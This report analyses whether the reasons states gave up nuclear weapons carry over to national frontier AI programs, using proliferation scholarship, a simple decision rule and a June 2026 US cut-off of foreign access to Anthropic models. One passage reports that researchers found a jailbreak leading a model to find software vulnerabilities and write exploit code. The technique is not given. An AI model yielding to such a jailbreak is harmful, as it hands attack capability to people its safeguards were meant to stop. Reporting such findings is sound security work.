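# Do the Reasons States Gave Up Nuclear Weapons Apply to National Frontier AI Programs?

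## Why states have held back from nuclear weapons, and what a national frontier AI program is

Most states that could build nuclear weapons have decided not to, a choice known as nuclear restraint. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026): the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some ability to make them. He says so few have the bomb because the vast majority of states weighed the costs and benefits and decided against it, and almost all of them stuck with that decision.

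Governments now face a choice about AI that is similar in some ways. The most capable models come from companies in the United States and China, and every other state has to decide whether to train its own, alone or with partners, or depend on someone else's. Whether the reasons that kept states from nuclear weapons could also keep them from training such models depends on what those reasons were, and scholars agree on that less than the small number of nuclear powers might suggest.

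### The forecasts of the 1960s

Few people in the early 1960s expected the number of nuclear powers to stay so low. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, President John F. Kennedy (1963) told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) reprints his earlier warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964.

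Kennedy's 1963 figures drew on a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his secretary of defense, had sent him a month before. It listed eight states that might go nuclear within a decade (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel) and expected many more to follow as the cost of a weapon fell by a factor of two to five. Analysts outside government were gloomier. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009), a Brookings Institution survey of sixty years of such forecasts, reports that the British writer Leonard Beaton thought in 1962 that the right incentives could deter new nuclear powers. Four years later, after China's first test, he projected 32 nuclear states by 1995.

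According to Yusuf, the forecasters' main mistake was to infer countries' intentions from their capabilities. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research body, used indices of technical and industrial strength to identify 12 countries that could make a bomb within five years. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, expressed the same assumption that year when he wrote that every country with the physical means to make atomic weapons had so far given in to the temptation. Four of McNamara's eight countries went on to build nuclear weapons (China, India, Israel and South Africa, which later dismantled its six warheads), but Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not.

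Asking about motives did not reliably identify which states would build the bomb. McNamara's memorandum rated China's motivation as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and that of the other five states as low or unclear. Two of those five, India and South Africa, later built nuclear weapons.

### Six explanations for restraint

Six restraint drivers recur in the scholarship. A restraint driver is a cause that scholars credit with leading a state to forgo a capability. Each of the six works only under certain conditions.

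A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend another, which reduces the other's need for its own nuclear weapons. The idea follows from the view that states seek the bomb when they face a serious military threat that they cannot meet by other means. The political scientist Scott Sagan called this view a near-consensus before challenging it. On this view, a guarantee works only if the protected state faces such a threat and believes its protector's promise.

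A protector can also use an alliance to pressure an ally that is considering nuclear weapons. *Toward a More Proliferated World* (Brewer, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2020) describes how Washington has threatened to cut its defence commitments to such allies or offered to enlarge them. This works when the ally cannot replace what the protector might withdraw, and when the protector cares more about stopping the program than about the ally's help against a common adversary.

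Cost includes the money, skilled people and years that a program requires. It restrains a state only if the state expects modest benefits. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said Pakistan was willing to "eat grass or leaves" for the bomb, and the country built one despite being poor.

Domestic coalitions are the firms, ministries, parties and publics whose combined interests determine a national decision. Etel Solingen, the political scientist most associated with explaining nuclear restraint through these coalitions, argues that governments whose supporters favour open trade and foreign investment are less likely to start weapons programs. Her argument applies only if the groups that could lose from a program hold power.

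Prestige can encourage a state to acquire nuclear weapons or to hold back from them. In Sagan's norms model, as the website South Asian Voices summarises it, either choice can symbolise a state's modernity and identity. A norm can restrain a state only if other states admire abstention and agree on what the state is abstaining from.

Hedging means keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons without building them. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves room for it, since members may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes. A hedge is worth having if the state could finish a weapon quickly and its rivals and allies notice that it could.

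How much each of these reasons explains is disputed. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, reviews the evidence and finds that security guarantees matter less than is commonly thought. He reports Solingen's finding that American and Soviet commitments did not lead North Korea, Iraq, Israel or Pakistan to renounce the bomb, while Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil reversed course for reasons unrelated to the lack of a guarantee. Potter does not consider this conclusive, but he notes that the few relevant statistical studies point the same way.

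He is similarly cautious about norms. A study he cites, by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, shows that the proportion of states with nuclear weapons activities fell after 1960. They partly credit a 1961 United Nations resolution against the spread of the bomb, after which newly independent states came to see being non-nuclear as the mark of a good citizen. But most of the 13 country studies in a project at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies found little evidence that norms alone explain much.

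Statistical work has not settled the argument. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the variables that this literature relies on and found that most explain the existing pattern weakly and that even fewer help to predict it. Etel Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, accepted that assessment. Sagan (2011), in *The Causes of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, also points to uncertainty about whether the lists of states that started and then abandoned programs are accurate or complete.

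### What counts as a national frontier AI program

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability available at the time. A national frontier AI program is a state-led or state-backed effort to train and control such a model, alone or with partners. This definition excludes a government that rents the best American model for its ministries, because it neither trains nor controls that model. It also excludes a government that pays for a modest model in the national language, because the model is not at the frontier. Politicians often use the looser label "sovereign AI" for either.

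Below a frontier program lie several cheaper choices, and it helps to think of them as a ladder.

1. *Buy access.* Ministries and firms pay a foreign company to use its model over the network. They get the best there is, for as long as the company and its government allow it.
2. *Adapt an open-weight model*, meaning one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough computing can run and modify it. Nobody can take back a copy that a state has already downloaded. Nobody has to publish the next version either.
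3. *Train a smaller national model.* The state controls it from end to end and accepts that it will be well below the frontier.
4. *Build jointly.* Several states share the cost of a large model, and have to share control of it.
5. *Build alone.*

Only the last two rungs can amount to a national frontier AI program, and only if the resulting model is near the frontier. How much a state gives up by staying on a lower rung depends on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and the cheap or open-weight alternatives. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observed that many models one generation behind the leading ones were free to download. If being a generation behind makes little difference to a tax office or a hospital, the second rung is enough for those uses.

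Much of the policy advice to states outside the United States and China concerns these lower rungs. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, defines sovereign AI strategies as those that let a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, and recommends four.

A state can *specialise* by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. It can then use that position to bargain for guaranteed access to models, but it risks losing the asset that gives it this leverage. Chatham House considers Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, a major strategic loss, and wants governments to have the power to block such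 sales.

A state *aligns* when it commits to one superpower's technology in return for access, infrastructure and lower costs. The paper cites the United Arab Emirates as a state that has done this from a position of strength. Aligning brings speed and stability but leaves the state less room for manoeuvre, so the paper recommends a written agreement that guarantees access and specifies when that guarantee can be suspended.

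To *share* is to pool money and bargaining power with other states, through common computing centres, joint research or matching procurement rules. The European Union has gone furthest in this, but the authors say it "will not become a frontier AI leader". They expect pooling to bring some autonomy and a stronger negotiating position.

Finally, a state can *hedge* by mixing suppliers, for example by using American cloud services alongside open-weight models and home-built systems for defence and sensitive government work. Japan does something like this. A mix like this takes expertise to manage, and it may make every supplier suspicious of the state.

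Chatham House uses "hedging" to mean spreading a state's dependence across several suppliers, whereas nuclear hedging means staying close to being able to build a weapon. A government could spread its dependence very well and be no closer to having its own frontier model. From here on, this report uses "hedging" in the nuclear sense.

On the ladder, alignment is a way of buying access on better terms. Sharing may reach the fourth rung or stop at joint purchasing, and hedging between suppliers combines the first three rungs. Specialising falls outside the ladder and is a source of bargaining power. None of the four strategies involves a state building alone, because the paper addresses states whose ambitions fall well short of that.

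### Restraint and incapacity

Restraint is a decision not to build something the state could build. A country with no reactors, enrichment plant or nuclear engineers has not restrained itself, even if its diplomats say it acted on principle. The same goes for AI, where governments may be more tempted to present necessity as prudence. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, and many governments that appear to have chosen foreign models never had another option.

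A state like that is no evidence for any of the six drivers, because it would have no frontier model even if its protector had been unreliable, its industry had been eager, and its public had wanted a national champion (a private firm that the government favours as its representative in the field). The useful cases are states that could have gone further and did not, and states that went ahead despite a driver that should have held them back.

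It is hard to judge which states could build nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (Sagan 2010) argues that journalists, diplomats and scholars had exaggerated the number of states able to build a bomb quickly, and that even careful studies used misleading measures of capability. Other assessments underestimated states' ability to build a bomb. The National Planning Association listed South Africa among the countries that had the technical capacity but not the money. In 1957, American intelligence thought China was more than a decade away from starting a program, but China tested a weapon seven years later.

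AI poses a further difficulty because the frontier moves. Kennedy pointed out in 1963 that a newcomer might test 10 or 15 times, end up with something far inferior to the superpowers' megaton weapons, and still have a bomb two or three times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. By contrast, a state that trains a model equal to the best of three years ago has spent a great deal and is still behind. So ability here has to mean the ability to keep up, which a state may have one year and lose by the next.

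Few states clearly could have built nuclear weapons, and the possible reasons for their restraint tend to occur together. American allies in Europe and Asia typically had a security guarantee, a protector willing to pressure them and an economy that depended on trade. Japan is the standard example. Many credit its restraint to American protection, Solingen credits domestic politics, and Maria Rost Rublee stresses how the NPT changed what Japan's elite thought the weapons were worth. One country is not enough to settle which explanation is right, and twenty countries in similar circumstances may not be enough either. Treaty membership is also weaker evidence of why states held back than one might hope. Potter cites work by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar showing that states in safe neighbourhoods, and states that would have found a bomb difficult to make, joined the NPT relatively quickly.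 The early signatories therefore included countries that were giving up very little.

### A rule for telling the drivers apart

The following rule is this reference's own device. No government calculates in this way, but it makes clear what each driver would have to change. A state builds if

**s(pL + V) > C + P**

where *s* is the chance that the program succeeds, *p* the chance that the foreign supplier withdraws access, *L* the loss if that happens, *V* the program's other value to the state, *C* its cost, and *P* the penalties that patrons impose for going ahead. The left side is what the state can expect to gain. Success gives it insurance, worth *pL*, together with whatever else the program is good for. *C* and *P* stand on their own because the state pays them even if the program fails. For nuclear weapons, read *p* as the chance that the protector fails to act when the moment comes,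 and *L* as the harm that follows.

As an example with invented numbers, let *s* = 0.5, *L* = 100, *V* = 30, *C* = 20 and *P* = 10. At *p* = 0.1, the left side is 0.5 × (10 + 30) = 20 and the right side is 30, so the state relies on its supplier. At *p* = 0.4, the left side is 35, so the state builds. The choice changes at *p* = 0.3, where the two sides are equal.

If *s* falls to 0.2, the left side reaches only 0.2 × 130 = 26 even when the state is certain to lose access, so fear of abandonment would not produce a program, however well founded. This is how the rule represents incapacity. When *s* is close to zero, the other terms hardly matter, so nobody can infer their size from the state's inaction.

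| Driver | Term it acts on | For nuclear weapons | What would correspond in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | lowers *p* | a believable promise of defence | an access guarantee: a promise that a foreign state may go on using the models |
| Alliance pressure | raises *P* | a threat to reduce protection | a threat to defence ties, trade or chip supplies |
| Cost | *C*, and through it *s* | fissile material, engineers, time | chips, data centres, power, researchers |
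| Domestic coalition | *V* and *C*, as those in power count them | exporters who fear isolation | firms that want the best tools, or subsidies for their own |
| Prestige norms | *V*, up or down | standing from having the bomb, or from forgoing it | standing from a national model; little so far from doing without |
| Hedging | lowers *L* | a short dash to a weapon if protection fails | a short dash to the frontier, if one is possible |

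The rule leaves out a good deal, including that governments often fear disaster more than an average of outcomes reflects. The terms also affect one another. For example, a patron might punish a program by cutting off access, in which case building raises *p*. If the patron also controls the supply of chips, as it may in AI, its pressure lowers *s* as well as raising *P*.

A perfect guarantee reduces *pL* to zero but leaves *V* unchanged. For most states that was enough in the nuclear case, because *V* was small. Robichaud writes that nuclear weapons have little value as military assets or political tools for the vast majority of the NPT's members. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro, 2016) opens with a quotation from Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, who thought that building a bomb there "would be stupid. We have no threats." A frontier model might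 be worth building even in a country that faces no threats. If *V* is 70 in the example above and *p* is zero, the left side comes to 35, so the state builds although it trusts its supplier completely.

### What research on the nuclear analogy has covered

Much has been written about AI and nuclear weapons, but most of it addresses other questions. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear domain for governing AI. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web by keyword for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then checked the reference lists. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that touched on the analogy without engaging a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendations.

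She sorted the works into four problem areas. Some works study the early years of a transformative technology, such as the attempts to keep fission research secret or the failed American plan of 1946 for international control. Others deal with security and strategy between rival powers. A large group proposes international institutions and agreements, often modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A newer group draws on nuclear regulation for domestic safety rules. None of the four areas covers states' reasons for forgoing a program.

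Several of the works propose ways for the leading states to stop others from developing advanced AI, or to persuade them to stop. These include restricting the supply of chips, as governments restrict fissile material, and a version of the NPT that would trade limits on advanced AI for a share of its benefits. They focus less on what the other states want and what would make them content to go without. Joslyn Barnhart's study of the space race is a partial exception, since it looks at prestige as a motive for technological competition. Hatz's search left out work in other languages and studies of national motives that didn't recommend a policy, so the gap may be somewhat narrower than it looks.

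Critics would say that the gap doesn't matter because the comparison is a poor one, and Klyman and Piliero make that case well. AI is a general-purpose technology, and no clear line separates its peaceful uses from its harmful ones in the way that enrichment to bomb grade separates a weapons program from a power station. Private firms lead its development. In 2023 they built 51 notable machine-learning models, while governments built two. A published model can also be copied anywhere. Klyman and Piliero do grant that both technologies depend on physical inputs that few actors control.

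Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear weapons differ, but argues that the analogy is still useful. In the works she reviewed, it serves three purposes that do not require the two to be closely alike. It provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing the AI rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the nuclear one. It offers warnings about what will fail. It also makes ambitious proposals more respectable, because serious people once made equally ambitious ones about nuclear weapons. If a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI, finding out why is useful in itself. She also notes the analogy's limits, including a warning from two of the writers she reviewed that the nuclear age is a sample of one.

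Her reply defends using nuclear history as a source of concepts and warnings, which is a lower bar than showing that a particular cause of restraint would operate again. Testing that stronger claim means applying the rule to each of the critics' differences in turn. If AI is useful throughout the civilian economy, *V* is large, and a security guarantee has less influence on a state's decision. Private firms can bear much of *C* themselves, and they may decide whether to build frontier systems before any ministry has considered the question. The lack of a clear line between peaceful and dangerous systems affects both norms and hedging, because each needs a recognisable stopping point.

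## The June 2026 American cut-off of foreign access to frontier models

Until June 2026, a government that relied on American models had to guess at *p*, the chance that its supplier would withdraw access. That month the United States barred foreigners everywhere from using the two newest models from Anthropic, a San Francisco AI company, and lifted the ban eighteen days later. This gave other states some evidence about *p*, though the evidence is harder to interpret than the first reactions implied.

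### From expansion to shutdown and back

In early April, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under an arrangement called Project Glasswing. The model was so good at finding security flaws in software that the company kept it from the general public. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* announced that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model to India*.

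On the same day, President Donald Trump issued an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as the law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

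Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. He required the company to obtain a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane. The Miami Herald reported that Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

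Access returned in stages, beginning with Americans. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He left the ban on Fable 5 in place. That day OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that officials had asked for this and that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

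Commerce lifted all the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. On 30 June, however, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to foreign organisations in Project Glasswing, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* described the model as still limited to selected American organisations.

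### The stated reason and Anthropic's objection

The ban followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking skills, so a jailbreak might have given a foreign intelligence service access to those skills.

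Anthropic thought the flaw was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the evening of the ban, it complained that Lutnick had given no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It later tested the Amazon findings on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for flaws this small, no company could release a new one. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

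Anthropic was judging its own product while preparing to list on the stock market, so its tests warrant some caution. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). He added that a different part of the department makes such assessments.

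### An export licence for answering a question

The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China, but it found no precedent for a letter covering every foreigner.

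Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Export regulations also let it require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Britain and Canada are not on that list, and the second ground does not explain why the order covered them.

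A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model stays on its server and only the reply crosses the border. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests existing law does not cover it.

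Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the department's best reply, that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology. Foreign developers can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay finds this reply a stretch because the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished, machine-readable form of a program as an export of its source code, even though a determined engineer can work backwards to the source code.

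A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. A ruling against the department would lower *p*, and the bill in Congress, if it passed, would give future cut-offs a stronger legal basis. But neither courts nor legislators restored the models in June. Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated.

Commerce gave up very little power when it ended the ban. When the department cleared the American institutions on 26 June, Lutnick kept the right to change the approved list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). According to the Reuters reporters Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, who saw his letter of 30 June, he also reserved the right to reimpose a licence "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic had committed to look for security risks, work with the government on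 protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's lawyers note that Lutnick set no criteria for a new ban and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Kessler testified that the is-informed letter went through no interagency review. Ordinary export licences go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but an is-informed letter does not need their agreement. So the officials who manage America's alliances had no required part in a decision to cut off all of its allies. Kessler also told the committee that AI companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

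### What allied leaders said

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said within two days that the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a limited number of American providers, Fortune (2026) reported. Soon afterwards, the cut-off overshadowed a working lunch on AI at the summit of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies in Evian, France.

President Emmanuel Macron, the summit's host, called the American move a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He also thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised how dangerous these models could be. His main argument was that France would not buy from these companies "if overnight, you can just flip the switch", as quoted in DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Narendra Modi of India, a guest at the summit, asked for "broad and inclusive" access.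 Britain, which Congress had shut out of nuclear cooperation through the McMahon Act of 1946, asked for an exemption, and Washington refused.

Most of these leaders asked for access, and few spoke of building a replacement. Macron spent part of the summit exploring whether companies could supply advanced models to Europe through "trusted partners", as Bloomberg reported in *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). He also said France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. That is roughly what a government following the rule would do when *p* rises, but a summit promise is much weaker evidence than a budget.

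The European Commission announced its plans to boost homegrown AI earlier in June, before the cut-off, so those plans cannot be a response to it. Ministers who already wanted money for national AI now had a better argument for it, and some later announcements will be old plans with a new justification. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, described the European mood as anxiety about dependence and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is". A program can count as an effect of the cut-off only if it is new or larger than its government had already planned.

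### Protection and access

Allied governments had depended on Washington for decades, and most of those with American protection did not build nuclear weapons. Under an access guarantee, they would depend on Washington in a different way.

Under a security guarantee, the ally never holds the weapon. Japan needs potential attackers to believe that the United States might launch a missile, but it does not need to be able to launch one itself. Under an access guarantee, the ally uses the capability itself every day in its banks, ministries and cyber-defence centres, and loses it when the supplier cuts off access.

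A doubtful promise is worth less for access to a model than for nuclear protection. An attacker who sees one chance in three that Washington would retaliate with nuclear weapons will probably not attack, so an ally can get most of the benefit of a security guarantee that it only half believes. A user who can reach a model only two days in three gets nothing from it on the third day, and cannot safely build anything important on it.

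In other ways, losing access is easier to bear than losing military protection. An ally whose protector will not fight finds this out during a war, while an ally that loses a model on a Friday evening can switch to a weaker one on Saturday. Under the rule, withdrawal of access probably has a higher *p* than withdrawal of protection and, for now, a much lower *L*.

An access guarantee also needs promises from both the company and its government, because private companies run the models. Anthropic had offered its foreign partners access and evidently wanted to keep serving them, but it could not promise that the Commerce Department would allow it.

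Treaties, troops, shared interests and sunk costs make security guarantees more believable, and AI has weaker versions of some of them.

A defence treaty commits a government publicly, so breaking it makes that government's other promises less credible. The leaders at Evian appealed to partnership and to American companies' profits, and none of them seems to have had a treaty on access to cite. The United States treated its military allies the same as everyone else. A written access agreement of the kind Chatham House recommends would at least have given Britain something to cite when it asked for an exemption.

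Troops stationed in an ally's territory make it hard for their government to stay out of a war there, since its own soldiers would be among the first to die. An American data centre on allied soil would not have given the ally similar protection in June, because the order depended on the user's nationality as well as the server's location. A copy of the model's trained parameters, held by the ally, would be a closer equivalent, but Anthropic's customers never receive these.

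Shared interests may have helped to shorten the ban, since Glasswing partners abroad maintain software and infrastructure that people in many other countries use, and American AI companies want foreign customers. But these interests did not prevent the ban or give allies priority when it began to lift.

Sunk costs discourage withdrawal only by the party that paid them. The United States has spent heavily on bases and joint commands abroad and would lose that investment by withdrawing. In AI, companies have made the investment, but a government official decides whether to cut off their customers. Lutnick sent the letter even though Anthropic had recently been valued at $965 billion and had just filed for a stock-market listing.

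Another source of credibility is the ability to retaliate against the supplier. Chatham House's advice to specialise rests on this, and *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) gives similar advice. Few countries besides the Netherlands can follow it.

### The rule with numbers

This example uses invented figures. Before June, a government puts *p* at 0.05. It would lose *L* = 100 if it lost access for good, its program has a chance *s* = 0.3 of succeeding, and cost and penalties together (*C* + *P*) come to 8. The program's other value, *V*, is zero, so only the fear of losing access can justify building.

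The expected value of the program is then 0.3 × 0.05 × 100 = 1.5. That is far below 8, so the government relies on its supplier. If the cut-off leads it to raise its estimate of *p* to 0.3, the expected value rises to 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9, and it builds. A government with a weaker industry, whose chance of success is only 0.1, would still rely on its supplier after the same revision, because its expected value would be 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3.

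| Chance of success (*s*) | Chance of losing access (*p*) | Expected value | Decision when cost and penalties are 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.5 | rely on the supplier |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 9 | build |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | rely on the supplier |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | rely on the supplier |

The stronger state would build once *p*, the probability of losing access, passed about 0.27, while the weaker state would build only if *p* passed 0.8.

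Most states are probably more like the weaker one. Clemens Fuest, president of Germany's ifo Institute, wrote in a research note a week after the ban that Europe controls less than 5 percent of global AI infrastructure, compared with 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. He wanted Europe to build more data centres, chip factories and power supply, which would raise *s*. But a state that builds because it no longer trusts the United States may still need American permission to buy the chips.

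The cut-off should make no difference to a state whose program has a large enough *V*. That state would have built the program before June and could truthfully give the economy as its reason.

### Does the episode prove that access is unreliable?

The case for alarm is that one official cut off every foreign user of the two models with a private letter, at about 90 minutes' notice, and kept the power to do it again. People who find this alarmist reply that the ban was short, that it concerned a cybersecurity problem at one American company, and that the government reversed it.

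The ban's short duration matters a great deal for *L*. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days when it disappeared, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and other capable models kept working throughout. The rule as set out so far uses a single *L* for both an interruption and a lasting loss.

Suppose instead that a short interruption causes a loss of 5 and a permanent one a loss of 100. If the stronger state now expects a short interruption with probability 0.5, and still puts the chance of a permanent one at 0.05, its program is worth 0.3 × (2.5 + 5) = 2.25. It should not build unless the June cut-off also raised its estimate of the chance of permanent loss above about 0.24, and an eighteen-day ban is weak evidence for that.

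The reply about motive also has some support. American officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026), and they did. The company also had an ongoing dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was legal warfare against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness.

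If the cut-off came from a dispute between Washington and one company, then nobody meant to harm the allies, but allies can lose access because of disputes they have no part in and cannot settle.

The limits on GPT-5.6 make a purely personal explanation less likely, since OpenAI had no comparable feud. Those limits also applied to Americans, which suggests that officials were worried more about the models themselves than about who was using them. Officials were also concerned about foreign users. Semafor reported that the administration had objected to Anthropic giving Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly with a South Korean telecommunications company in mind. If officials are worried about what the models can do, that worry will return with each more capable model.

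The reversal shows that the drawbacks of keeping a ban in place can outweigh the reasons for it, at least when the company cooperates. It is weaker evidence for cases where an ally's own conduct is the problem. Washington negotiated with Anthropic, which could train a better filter and promise early access to future models. Canada and Britain had nothing comparable to fix. If a future administration withheld a model to win a trade dispute, the June reversal would be little help in predicting how long the ban might last.

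A reasonable government should therefore sharply raise its estimate of the risk of interruptions, and raise its estimate of the risk of permanent loss much less. That justifies keeping a second supplier and a downloaded open-weight model ready for work that cannot stop, which lowers *L* at far less cost than a frontier program. This remedy depends on the frontier premium staying small. Winter-Levy expects American restrictions to tighten if progress speeds up and the best systems pull far ahead of the alternatives, and the spare model would then be a poor substitute when it was most needed.

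## Britain: an ally shut out in 1946 and again in 2026

Britain unsuccessfully asked Washington to exempt it from the June 2026 cut-off. In 1946, Congress shut Britain out of nuclear weapons technology that British scientists had helped create, and within five months British ministers decided to build their own bomb. The United States later resumed sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, so Britain is the best historical precedent for an ally that builds in order to regain access.

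### The McMahon Act

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need between one and ten kilograms of uranium-235, where other physicists had assumed tons. Britain started a weapons project and was at first so far ahead of the United States that British officials never answered an American offer of a joint project in August 1941. Within a year the Americans had overtaken them. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Winston Churchill in July 1942 that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should seek a merger while it still had something to contribute.

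Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed at Quebec in August 1943 to merge their countries' atomic bomb projects. Britain accepted American limits on its post-war commercial use of atomic energy, and British scientists went to work at Los Alamos and other American sites. In September 1944 the two leaders privately agreed to continue the partnership after the war, but the agreement did not bind Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, and American officials mislaid their copy of it. Truman signed a communiqué in November 1945 that promised full cooperation, but the following April he told the prime minister, Clement Attlee, that it did not oblige the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant.

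In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with other countries, including the wartime partners. The History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2022) gives several American motives. The administration hoped to use its nuclear monopoly as leverage over the Soviet Union, and a spy scandal in Canada had just exposed a British atomic scientist as a Soviet agent. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

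### The decision of January 1947

Attlee handled atomic policy through a small committee of ministers, GEN 75. When it discussed a uranium enrichment plant in October 1946, the two economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, objected that the country could not afford one. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, overruled them. He said Britain had to have the bomb, with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". The American secretary of state had recently lectured him, and he did not want any future foreign secretary to put up with the same.

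The official minutes omit that remark. *The Nuclear Certificate*, the introduction to a British Academy collection of cabinet papers on the bomb, traces it to a 1982 television documentary in which Sir Michael Perrin, an adviser at the meeting, recalled it 36 years later.

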